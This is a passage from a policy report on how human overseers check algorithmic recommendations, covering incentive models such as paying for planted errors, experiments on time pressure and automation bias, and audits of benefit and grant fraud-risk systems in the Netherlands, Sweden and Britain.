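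Alternatively, participants may already have been trying but lacked knowledge that money could not give them. They caught 82% of errors that looked like mistyped numbers, but only 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Everyone had the same short tutorial, so the experiment cannot show whether better training would have helped with the harder errors. The gap is still a reason for an organisation to find out which mistakes its overseers miss before deciding to pay them more.

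Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than the bonus did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate, even though they also rejected more correct figures. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57%, and accepting them all 43%. With an AI that was usually right, the sceptics' advantage might disappear or reverse.

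*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on human-AI decisions and found 41 that mentioned a fixed payment but no bonus. Participants on fixed pay, like those in the Washington CV experiment, earn the same however carelessly they check, which may partly explain why they accept bad advice. Employees might check more carefully because they could lose their jobs, or less carefully if their employer rewards speed.

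### Why rare errors make checking expensive

Paying for accuracy becomes harder as AI improves. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, people who check a very reliable AI almost always find nothing wrong, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. A company might sensibly respond by delaying a better AI, trusting the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert.

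Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and the employer cannot see the overseer's effort and can pay only according to whether the final decisions are right. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right decisions, the average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as p falls.

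Suppose that checking a case takes effort worth £0.50 to the overseer and reveals any error the AI has made. An overseer who doesn't check still earns the reward for a correct decision whenever the AI is right, so checking raises the chance of earning it only by p, the probability that the AI is wrong. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if p times the reward is at least £0.50.

| The AI is wrong in | Reward needed for each right decision | Cost of 1,000 decisions | Errors caught |
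|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | £5 | £5,000 | 100 |
| 1 case in 100 | £50 | £50,000 | 10 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | £500 | £500,000 | 1 |

In every row, £500 of the payment covers the overseer's effort. The rest is an incentive to make that effort, and most of it rewards decisions that the AI would have got right anyway.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the payment must still grow without limit as errors become rarer. This includes cleverer rules, such as a prize for a perfect record, random spot checks or a comparison with other reviewers. But the minimum they derive for these rules grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p if the overseer values every extra pound equally. Between the first and last rows of the table, 1/p grows a hundredfold while its logarithm only triples. The proof doesn't establish that any practical rule could get costs down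 to this minimum.

The result also depends on payments never falling below zero. An employer who could fine an overseer £500 for each missed error would not have to pay £500 for each right decision. Most employers can't impose such fines, but the threat of dismissal has a similar effect if the job is worth keeping. The model also leaves out the fact that some overseers would check conscientiously without a bonus.

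The paradox can matter even in child welfare and bail, where risk tools are often wrong, because an overseer's reason to check depends on how often checking would reveal an error. In close decisions, like those in the Washington CV experiment, a tool can favour one group without any single choice looking wrong. Paying recruiters for accuracy would then give them almost no reason to look for the bias.

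Where a bias produces recognisable errors, disclosing it could make oversight cheaper. Suppose the tool in the table is wrong in 1 case in 100 overall, but in 1 in 20 for a particular group. An overseer who knows this needs a reward of £10 instead of £50 to make checking that group's cases worthwhile. Knowledge at Wharton similarly reports that an AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee than a uniformly reliable one, because people know where to look.

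Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, give another reason why AI could make careful work more expensive. They assume that AI reduces the effort needed for acceptable work more than the effort needed for excellent work. Workers then save more effort by being careless, so employers have to pay them more to be careful.

Suppose a right decision is worth £100 to a firm, and a careful worker is always right while a careless one is right 80% of the time. Careful work costs the worker £10 of effort and careless work £6. If the firm pays only for right decisions, it must offer £20 for each to make careful work worthwhile, which leaves a profit of £80. AI then cuts the cost of careful work to £8 and of careless work to £2. The firm would now have to offer £30 to get careful work, leaving a profit of £70, but could earn £78 by accepting careless work and paying just enough to cover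 the worker's effort.

The firm chooses careless work, and one decision in five is now wrong. Its profit has fallen by £2, and the worker's gain, after accounting for effort, has fallen from £10 to nothing. This result is theoretical and depends on the assumption about effort, but it shows how an employer could choose to pay for rubber-stamping while describing the role as oversight.

### Paying for planted errors

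Yin and colleagues propose a solution to the paradox. The employer inserts errors into a small, random share of the AI's recommendations and pays the overseer a bonus for each of these errors they correct. The overseer knows that the inserted errors exist but not where they are, and so has to check every case to find them.

If the employer plants errors in 5% of cases and the effort cost is the same £0.50, a bonus of £10 is enough to make checking worthwhile. The employer pays about 50 bonuses, or £500, per 1,000 cases. This cost is the same whether the AI itself errs in one case in ten or one in a thousand, because the incentive depends on how many errors the employer plants.

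Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations with existing survey and protein data, not by paying people, so its effect on real overseers is unknown. It would also face several practical difficulties:

- The employer must know the right answer for each planted case. That is possible for emissions tables but often not for job applicants.
- Overseers must not be able to recognise planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes. Past mistakes look more natural, but an employer needs a supply of them, and it will have few examples of mistakes that nobody noticed.
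- In a yes-or-no decision, an overseer who overturned every recommendation would collect every bonus. The model ignores this because it assumes that people never change a right answer to a wrong one, which Beck and colleagues' participants often did. An employer would also have to penalise mistaken overrides.
- A false recommendation about a real person could do harm if the overseer missed it. The employer would have to stop the decision before it took effect, or plant only closed or invented cases.

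Planted errors would also encourage overseers to look for the kinds of mistake the employer had planted. If these were all obvious, such as the tool rejecting a plainly qualified applicant, overseers could earn every bonus and still miss a bias that affected only close decisions.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a related exercise in which an organisation deliberately gives its staff wrong AI advice to see who follows it. It outlines an experiment to test whether such drills, combined with simple warnings, would reduce overreliance. A drill would serve partly as training, by showing staff what they had missed, and also as an incentive if their managers saw the results.

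### What deadlines do

Time pressure should make advice harder to check and lead people to accept more of it. The evidence mostly supports this, but the effect on decision quality is less clear.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

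The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, and moved to the wrong side after the AI gave a wrong estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without time pressure and 19 of 280 with it, about 7% in each case. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because nobody repeated the task without AI to show how much estimates vary on their own.

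When automation bias occurred, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure appeared to make the bias more severe. But they did not test this difference statistically, and errors varied so widely that a gap of this size between two sets of 19 estimates could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase.

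Greater reliance was not necessarily a mistake. When the experts worked alone, their average error was 13.6 percentage points without a deadline and 15.3 with a ten-second limit. With the AI, it was 11.7 and 12.2, so they were more accurate with the AI and the time limit than with neither. However, wrong advice moved 38 correct estimates to the wrong side of the 25% threshold, while right advice moved only 29 wrong ones to the right side, which shows that average accuracy can improve even as results get worse at the point where a decision changes.

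In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect on reliance. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its advice at once, while others had to give their own answer first.

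The researchers first had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Participants who saw the advice immediately did not rely on it significantly more in the timed blocks. But once people had worked with a timer, they kept working in much the same way without one. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. In the table, accuracy includes half marks for second-best medicines, and overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed.

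| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: accuracy | 66% | 51% |
| No AI: seconds per puzzle | 86 | 44 |
| Advice at once: accuracy | 77% | 74% |
| Advice at once: overreliance | 41% | 59% |
| Advice at once: seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first: accuracy | 79% | 76% |
| Own answer first: overreliance | 36% | 44% |
| Own answer first: seconds per puzzle | 79 | 55 |

Timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points among people who saw the AI's advice immediately, but their accuracy hardly fell and they worked almost twice as fast. Following the AI saved them time on the puzzles it got right, which roughly made up for the extra mistakes. The time saved would do little to justify those mistakes in a system where they fell mainly on one group, because that group would suffer most of the harm while everyone else got quicker decisions.

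If habits persist at work as they appeared to in the first experiment, an overseer who learns the job during a busy period may keep the same shortcuts in a quiet one, and easing the workload later may not restore careful checking. However, the experiment lasted only 20 minutes, and participants may simply have become quicker with practice.

Time pressure can also make people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on it. A plausible explanation is that people in a hurry do whatever takes least effort, which is to accept the advice if they see it first and to keep their own answer if they have already given one. An organisation that can't give its overseers more time could therefore ask for their judgement before showing them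 the recommendation, as the child-welfare teams in Colorado did. This would protect them from the AI's bias, but their own biases could still affect their decisions.

### Accountability in the laboratory

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is some of the best evidence that an incentive other than money can make people check an automated aid's advice.

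The result does not mean that every kind of accountability helps. In Holstein and colleagues' formula, accountability for accuracy raises β, the penalty for a wrong decision, which makes checking more worthwhile. Requiring people to justify only their overrides is more like raising λ.

### Training and incentives together

No experiment found so far has varied both overseers' training and their incentives. Holstein and colleagues gave everyone the same tutorial, varied only the pay, and left combining incentives with training to future research. Beck and colleagues varied pay and the work needed for a correction, but also gave everyone the same instructions. In the trials with physicians in Pakistan, every participant had taken an AI course. Comparing effect sizes across these studies would be misleading because the tasks, participants and mistakes differed.

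None of the experiments on pay, workload and time pressure involved bias against a group. Participants judged images, emissions tables, tumour cells and puzzles, all of which had right answers they could try to work out. The Joint Research Centre's experiment did involve group bias and paid overseers by results, but it used the same pay rule for everyone within each sector. It is therefore unknown whether a bonus or a lighter workload would lead overseers to correct unfair recommendations.

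Testing training and incentives separately could make both seem ineffective, even if combining them would work. Suppose a tool is right about 72% of applicants from a disadvantaged group, and overseers again gain 10 points for each correct decision and lose 10 for each wrong one. Training raises their own accuracy from 75% to 85%, and a lighter workload reduces the effort of judging a case themselves from 4 points to 1. The table shows how accurate the tool must be for them to accept its advice.

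| | Heavy workload | Light workload |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.55: they accept, and 72% of decisions are right | 0.70: they accept, and 72% of decisions are right |
| Trained | 0.65: they accept, and 72% of decisions are right | 0.80: they work cases out, and 85% of decisions are right |

Real overseers differ from one another, so the change would be less abrupt. But the example shows why an experiment needs all four groups. An organisation that tried the training alone and then a reduced caseload alone would conclude that neither worked. Researchers testing practice on biased recommendations could create the four groups by also giving a random half of the overseers a reduced caseload.

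## Audits of public-sector algorithms in the Netherlands and Sweden

Audits in the Netherlands and Sweden have found bias against certain groups in systems that governments used to choose people for checks. Most auditors examined whom a system flagged, but not what staff did afterwards. The clearest exception is an audit of DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, where staff picked students from a list ranked by risk. Their choices widened the gap between students with and without a migration background more than the ranking did.

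### The risk model in the childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, which the government pays in advance and checks later. In the childcare benefits scandal, which drew wide attention in 2019, the tax authority's benefits department wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros. The department used a risk model, among other methods, to choose whom to check.

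The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated how the department used nationality, and published its findings in July 2020. According to its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the applicant's home and the childcare provider, and produced a score from 0 to 1. In principle, staff checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

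One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Being foreign raised the risk score, although it could not produce a high score by itself.

The authority applied a legal rather than a statistical test. It asked whether the department needed nationality for this purpose, and whether it had an objective justification for treating people differently because of it. It answered no to both questions and found the practice unlawful and discriminatory. It reached the same conclusion about the department's use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud, including requests for lists of every applicant with a particular nationality.

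In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The department removed the nationality indicator from the model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. The department's director corrected the 2017 statement in 2019, and the department stopped using the model for good in July 2020. In a 2021 letter to parliament, the junior finance minister recalled having accepted the regulator's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The regulator fined the finance minister that year.

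The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) later reported that staff had checked about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019 after the model selected them. Compared with everyone who received the benefits, this group had a larger share of single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. The Staatssecretaris also identified a second indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the department used to estimate how long they had lived in the country. Removing the first indicator would therefore not have removed nationality from the model.

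This is evidence that the model selected some groups more often than others. It doesn't show how often the model was wrong about each group. An earlier analysis could not have shown that either, because nobody had checked a comparable set of applications that the model had not selected.

### What staff did with the flagged applications

Dutch officials handling a flagged application could not see which indicators had raised its score. They could check whether the application met the legal conditions, but could not identify and discount a score that rested partly on nationality. In Allegheny County, by contrast, child-welfare staff could compare a score with the family's records and reject it if the two did not match.

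The legal conditions themselves caused harm. Until the end of 2019, the department applied the rules so strictly that an official could stop a family's childcare benefit and demand the money back because some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. An official who checked a file carefully and followed the rules could still ruin a family. Giving officials more independence from the model would not have prevented this, because the same harsh rule applied no matter how a file had been selected.

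In December 2024 the benefits agency, by then separate from the tax authority, published its own study of how staff had treated people after the model selected them. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024) reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications for childcare and rent benefit, and that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. This could mean that the model was good at finding mistakes, that staff were strict, or both.

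To find out whether staff had been unusually harsh, agency employees compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 from other checks. Two professors reviewed the method and results. The table shows only the childcare half of the sample because the agency later concluded that its comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable.

| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Selected because the benefit was large |
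|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 600 | 600 |
| Staff phoned the applicant or a third party | 96 | 77 |
| Applicant did not fully answer a request for information | 221 | 197 |
| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Staff marked the person for manual checks in future | 233 | 186 |
| Applicant challenged the decision | 67 | 81 |
| Challenge succeeded | 46 | 51 |

The agency found no sign that staff treated people more harshly if the model had selected them. Staff marked these people for future checks more often, so every later change to the claim also went to an official. But they also phoned them more often and sent them more reminders.

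The study is weaker evidence of fair treatment than this suggests. For each outcome, the agency chose equal numbers of files from the two groups, such as 100 stopped benefits from the model's selections and 100 from the comparison group. The study therefore could not test whether staff stopped benefits more often after the model selected someone, which is probably the most important kind of harshness. People in the comparison group had also been referred to staff as high-risk. If a high-risk label made officials suspicious, it would have affected both groups equally, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

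Staff treated both groups poorly. The law required them to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of information, but they did so in only about a third of the model's cases and 7% of the others. Most applicants who challenged a decision won, but their cases may have been stronger than most, which may also be true of the appeals against UnitedHealth.

The employees who reviewed the files recorded what their colleagues had done without judging whether it was right. They found no written references to nationality, and the agency concluded that nationality had not affected the manual checks. But an official influenced by a foreign name would be unlikely to write that down. The agency did not compare Dutch and foreign applicants with similar files, so nobody knows whether staff showed the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for in their experiments with Dutch participants.

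The agency has since deleted future-check markers that were more than a year old, tightened the rules for adding them, and ended its practice of stopping benefits at the same time as it sent the reminder. At the end of 2024 it was testing a new selection model for rent benefit.

### How DUO chose students for home visits

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple risk profile to look for students who only pretended to have moved out. The profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Younger students, vocational students and those registered close to their parents scored higher.

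DUO employees then provided the human oversight by going through each region's list in order of score and picking students to investigate. They had instructions to leave out some groups, such as students in student houses or care institutions. Inspectors visited the student's address or questioned neighbours, and DUO decided whether to take back the grant.

After journalists reported in 2023 that DUO mostly accused students with a migration background, the education ministry hired the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) draws on 52 interviews, about 3,500 documents and DUO's own data. DUO did not record ethnicity, so PwC compared students from neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background with students from other neighbourhoods.

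PwC used the 80% rule, which US government agencies have applied since 1978. The rule divides the majority's chance of selection by the minority's and counts the process as biased if the result is below 80%. For example, if employees pick 1% of the majority and 2% of the minority, the result is 50%. The risk profile failed this test in a few years, and the home visits failed it in one year. PwC found the main problem in the employees' selection. PwC also reported that 69% of the students selected for further investigation had not misused the grant.

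Neighbourhood is a rough substitute for a student's own background. A few months later, Statistics Netherlands supplied figures on where students and their parents were born, for groups of students rather than individuals. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used these figures in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) to follow students through each step. The table's 2019 figure for all recipients is calculated from the addendum's numbers for students who were and were not picked.

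| Share of students with a non-European migration background | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All students with the grant | 22.0% | about 39% |
| Students whom the profile rated high-risk | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Students whom employees picked for a check | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Number of students picked | 2,810 | 740 |

In 2014 the risk profile was biased, and the employees' choices made the bias much worse. The profile never used migration background, but two of its criteria, level of education and distance from parents, were closely related to it. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those on the lowest vocational courses and 13% of those at universities, and they tended to live nearer their parents. They were also older on average, which worked slightly in their favour but did not offset the other two criteria.

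In 2019 almost all of the disparity arose when employees selected students. By then most recipients were vocational students, so type of education differed less between the groups. Many students born outside Europe also had no risk rating because DUO did not know where their parents lived. Overall, the profile was slightly less likely to rate students with a non-European background high-risk than students of Dutch origin, but employees were still 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background.

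### Why employees widened the gap

Part of the 2014 increase may have come from employees working down the list in order, because students with a non-European background were more common near the top. But this cannot easily explain all of it, since these students made up only 43.5% of even the highest risk category. Employees were 5.5 times as likely to pick a student with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin among students the profile rated high-risk, and 1.8 times as likely among those it rated low-risk.

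This does not prove that employees were prejudiced, and Algorithm Audit found no evidence that they were, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose. The instructions could have produced much of the disparity. Suppose 100 students have a high score, and 36 of them have a non-European background. If 32 of the other 64 live in student houses but only 2 of the 36 do, leaving out student houses raises the share of students with a non-European background from 36% to 52%. According to PwC, students without a migration background are overrepresented in such houses. Other instructions directed employees towards students registered with relatives or close to their parents, so distance was counted twice.

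The way DUO organised the checks made such a bias hard to notice. A small team carried out the analysis, the selection and the final decision, with little internal control and no regular quality checks. Nobody could reconstruct why an employee had picked one student and not another. DUO's annual reports to the ministry dealt mainly with money, and in PwC's view this meant that managers were implicitly guided by the share of grants they took back. That would have given the team a reason to keep looking where it had found misuse before. Some interviewees also said that continuing to check the minority group was a useful deterrent.

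Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Documents from February 2010, before the system officially began, show that officials knew the selection mainly picked out vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. Team meeting notes from 2013 mention "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports. PwC found no sign that anyone corrected the bias between 2012 and 2023. The people who knew this were not necessarily the ones selecting students, but the case suggests that knowing about a bias does little to correct it if nobody is responsible for acting on that knowledge.

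The DUO investigations are the best evidence in these audits that human review can make a biased system worse. They do not test the effect of incentives or training, because every employee worked under the same arrangements. If DUO had kept a record of who made each selection and why, auditors could at least have checked whether a few people accounted for most of the disparity.

### How selection distorts the record of fraud

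An agency finds fraud only among the people it checks, so its records can give a misleading picture of who commits fraud even if it judges every case carefully. The DUO figures for 2014 show how large this effect can be. The numbers of students and checks in the table are derived from Algorithm Audit's figures. The last two rows assume that inspectors found misuse in 31% of checks in both groups, in line with PwC's overall figure, and made no mistakes.

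| | Non-European background | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the grant | 54,700 | 193,950 |
| Students picked for a check | 1,780 (3.2%) | 1,030 (0.5%) |
| Misuse found | 550 | 320 |
| Misuse found per 1,000 students | 10.1 | 1.7 |

Students with a non-European background make up 22% of recipients but 63% of recorded offenders, which makes them appear to cheat six times as often as everyone else. But inspectors treated both groups identically, and a check was equally likely to uncover misuse in either, so the whole difference comes from whom DUO chose to check. If checks uncovered misuse at a different rate, the number of recorded offenders would change, but the ratio between the groups would not, provided the rate was the same for both.

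The hit rates seem to have differed between the groups. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be on the list for a check, but only 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse. Among students on the list, those with a non-European background were therefore about half as likely to have a visit that found no misuse. PwC compared neighbourhoods over a longer period and found no disproportionate difference in how often checks led DUO to take back a grant.

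The higher hit rate could reflect more misuse in this group, but it could also come from how employees picked cases or how inspectors judged what they saw. Algorithm Audit attributes most of the recorded overrepresentation to excessive checking and says that the data cannot show whether the groups misused the grant at different rates. Random checks would have avoided the distortion, but DUO had checked too few students at random to compare the groups.

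Between 79% and 85% of the students who formally objected to a decision had a non-European background. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so an auditor who examined only that stage would have found no bias. Equal treatment at that stage could not correct the record, because an objection can only remove a student from it, rightly or wrongly, and cannot add students whom DUO never checked.

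The distortion grows if the record then guides the next round of checks. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how police officers who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with average crime record more crime there, and a model trained on their records will predict more. The same could have happened with the childcare benefits model if its examples of incorrect applications came from earlier checks. DUO's profile did not learn from results, but DUO's employees could learn from them. PwC warns that the employees' selection risked confirming itself, since people who mostly investigate one group will mostly find offenders in that group.

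### A bias search without data on ethnicity

An agency that does not record ethnicity might still be able to find such a bias. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for doing this on 214,599 students from the 2014 data. The software repeatedly split the students into groups with similar characteristics to find groups that the profile rated high-risk at different rates. It then checked the differences on the fifth of the data it had set aside.

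| Group found by the software | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students and more living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The researchers measured fairness by demographic parity, which means no outcome disparity. They could not use error disparity for the whole population because DUO knew the true answer only for the 3,179 students its staff had reviewed.

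The method worked, but the test was easy. The software grouped students by education, age and distance, the same characteristics that determined their scores, so it was bound to find groups with different scores. The important finding, that the high-scoring group contained many more students with a migration background, still required figures from Statistics Netherlands. The method also examined only the profile, so if used alone in 2019, it would have missed the step that caused most of the disparity.

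### What DUO and the government did

DUO initially described its risk profile as simple and effective and stressed that it made no direct distinction between groups. In March 2024, the government nonetheless apologised for indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group. The data protection authority also found discrimination in November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reports that the authority found no objective justification for the profile's criteria.

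DUO had already switched to random checks in the summer of 2023. In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every financial penalty resulting from the old system. In a letter of April 2026, the education minister accepted that the state was also liable for damages (Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026). About 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty will each be offered €500. About 10,000 who had both a visit and a penalty can choose between €2,000 plus interest and an individual assessment. The scheme should cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and run until 2030.

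Some of the compensation will go to students who did live with their parents. The minister accepts this because DUO obtained its evidence against them unlawfully. A biased selection can therefore invalidate even an agency's correct decisions. DUO is working on a new procedure for checks and will handle the compensation itself, although some former students doubt that it can do so objectively.

### The Court of Audit's wider examinations

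In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, assessed nine government algorithms against basic requirements for management, data quality, privacy, security and ethics. Six failed one or more of the requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crimes such as burglary would occur.

This kind of audit can cover many systems, but it checks whether an organisation has suitable controls, not whether they work. An agency could pass by requiring an official to review each recommendation, even if officials approve everything. DUO's profile would also have looked harmless on some points, since it was simple, easy to explain and always subject to human review.

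In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations and counted 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only about 5% of all the systems appeared in the government's public register. Outsiders who wanted to know how staff used the output of the other systems had no register entry to start from.

### Sweden's fraud-risk model

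Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to give a risk score to each claim for temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who miss work to care for a sick child. Staff investigated the claims with high scores. In 2018 the Social Insurance Inspectorate, an independent government body, concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the conclusion and kept using the model.

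Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later obtained the inspectorate's data on about 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. They reported in November 2024 that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree.

The Swedish data are more informative than the Dutch records because they include about 1,000 people chosen at random. Auditors can use this random sample to estimate how common mistaken claims are among men and women, or among people born in Sweden and abroad, regardless of the model's assessment of them. They can then check whether the model selects a group more often than its rate of mistaken claims justifies. They still have to rely on the agency's investigators to determine which claims were wrong. If investigators judged one group more harshly,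 random selection would not reveal it, and neither the inspectorate nor the journalists tested for this by having other people review the same files.

Sweden's data protection authority opened its own inspection, but closed it in November 2025 without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the agency had since stopped using it. The agency said it had suspended the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and had no plans to bring it back. Employers now send the agency data on absences, which it expects to use instead of the model to find mistaken claims.

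## Audits of benefit and hiring tools in Britain and New York

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) defends its fraud-risk model partly by saying that a person always makes the final decision. It has published figures on whom the model flags and whom staff then refuse, but no test of whether those refusals are right. New York City requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, but a tool may not need one if recruiters keep enough discretion. The department and the city both treat human involvement as a safeguard without evidence that it works.

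### How staff review requests for advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance, which they repay later. A machine learning model scores these requests for fraud risk and sends the riskiest to staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), who approve or refuse them. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's own fairness analysis, covers the year to March 2025, when DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

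Staff who review a flagged request do not see its score, and DWP does not tell them that the model flagged it. They also receive some requests that the model rated low-risk. This should prevent them from deferring to the score, although they may still assume that a request has reached them for a reason. Because they don't know which requests the model flagged, they also cannot correct for its known tendency to flag older people.

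DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), gives "N/A" under required training. Staff may well have had general training in checking claims. Training on the model's weaknesses would be of limited use to staff who don't know when it is involved.

### Whom the model flagged and whom staff refused

DWP compared how often the model flagged each group and how often staff refused the flagged requests. It calls the second comparison "outcome disparity", although it measures how often staff upheld a flag, not how often a group received a decision. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group. The last column multiplies the other two to estimate each group's relative likelihood of being both flagged and refused.

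| Group, and whom DWP compared it with | Flagged by the model | Refused by staff once flagged | Flagged and refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (with 35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 (with 35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 (with 35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 (with 35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over (with 35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11 |
| Non-UK nationals (with UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
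| Couples (with single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| People reporting an illness (with those who did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

Staff evidently did not refuse everything the model flagged, because then every figure in the third column would be 1. Their decisions narrowed the gap for claimants aged 55 to 65, widened it for those under 35 and left it almost unchanged for non-UK nationals. The figures for people aged 66 and over are unreliable because this group made up only 0.1% of the requests.

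It is unclear whether these changes were improvements. Staff may have refused older people less often because they caught the model's mistakes, or because they were reluctant to suspect older people of fraud.

DWP accepts a disparity if a group's rates of flags and refusals differ from those of other claimants in the same direction, since a group with more fraud should receive more of both. By this standard, it was satisfied with the results for younger claimants, couples and people reporting an illness. It found the results for non-UK nationals and people over 45 inconsistent and promised to retrain the model. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model.

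This standard is too lenient towards the model when applied to couples. The model flagged couples slightly less often than single claimants, but staff refused flagged couples only about a quarter as often as flagged single people. If staff were right, the model was far too suspicious of couples, yet DWP counted this as a good result because both rates were lower for couples.

Even when staff refuse the same share of flagged requests in each group, more honest people in one group can face extra checks. Suppose 10,000 UK nationals and 10,000 non-UK nationals request advances, and the model flags 100 of the first group and 227 of the second. If staff correctly refuse 30% of the flagged requests in each group, 70 honest UK nationals and 159 honest non-UK nationals face an extra check. Only the ratio of flags in this example comes from DWP, which did not publish the underlying rates.

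When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud control had selected. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

### The human decision as both safeguard and yardstick

DWP calls human review "the ultimate safeguard". But it also uses staff decisions to judge the model's accuracy, by counting every refusal as a correct referral. If staff asked foreign nationals for more proof and refused those who couldn't supply it, these refusals would make the model look more accurate. The similar refusal rates for UK and non-UK nationals therefore cannot rule out bias in the model or the staff.

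The analysis does not measure what human review achieved. It does not give the share of flagged requests that staff approved, so an outsider cannot calculate an adherence rate. It also does not report that anyone independently checked a sample of staff decisions.

DWP already has some of the data it would need. It sends staff a random sample of requests that includes low-risk ones, and reports that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the sample. (DWP says the sample combines high- and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it drew the same share of each, because a sample that was half high-risk could not produce a ratio above 2.) If the sample is large enough, DWP could break it down by age and nationality to estimate how often staff find fraud in each group regardless of the model's assessment, as Sweden's random sample made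 possible. A second official could decide some of the same cases without seeing the first decision, which would show how consistent staff are.

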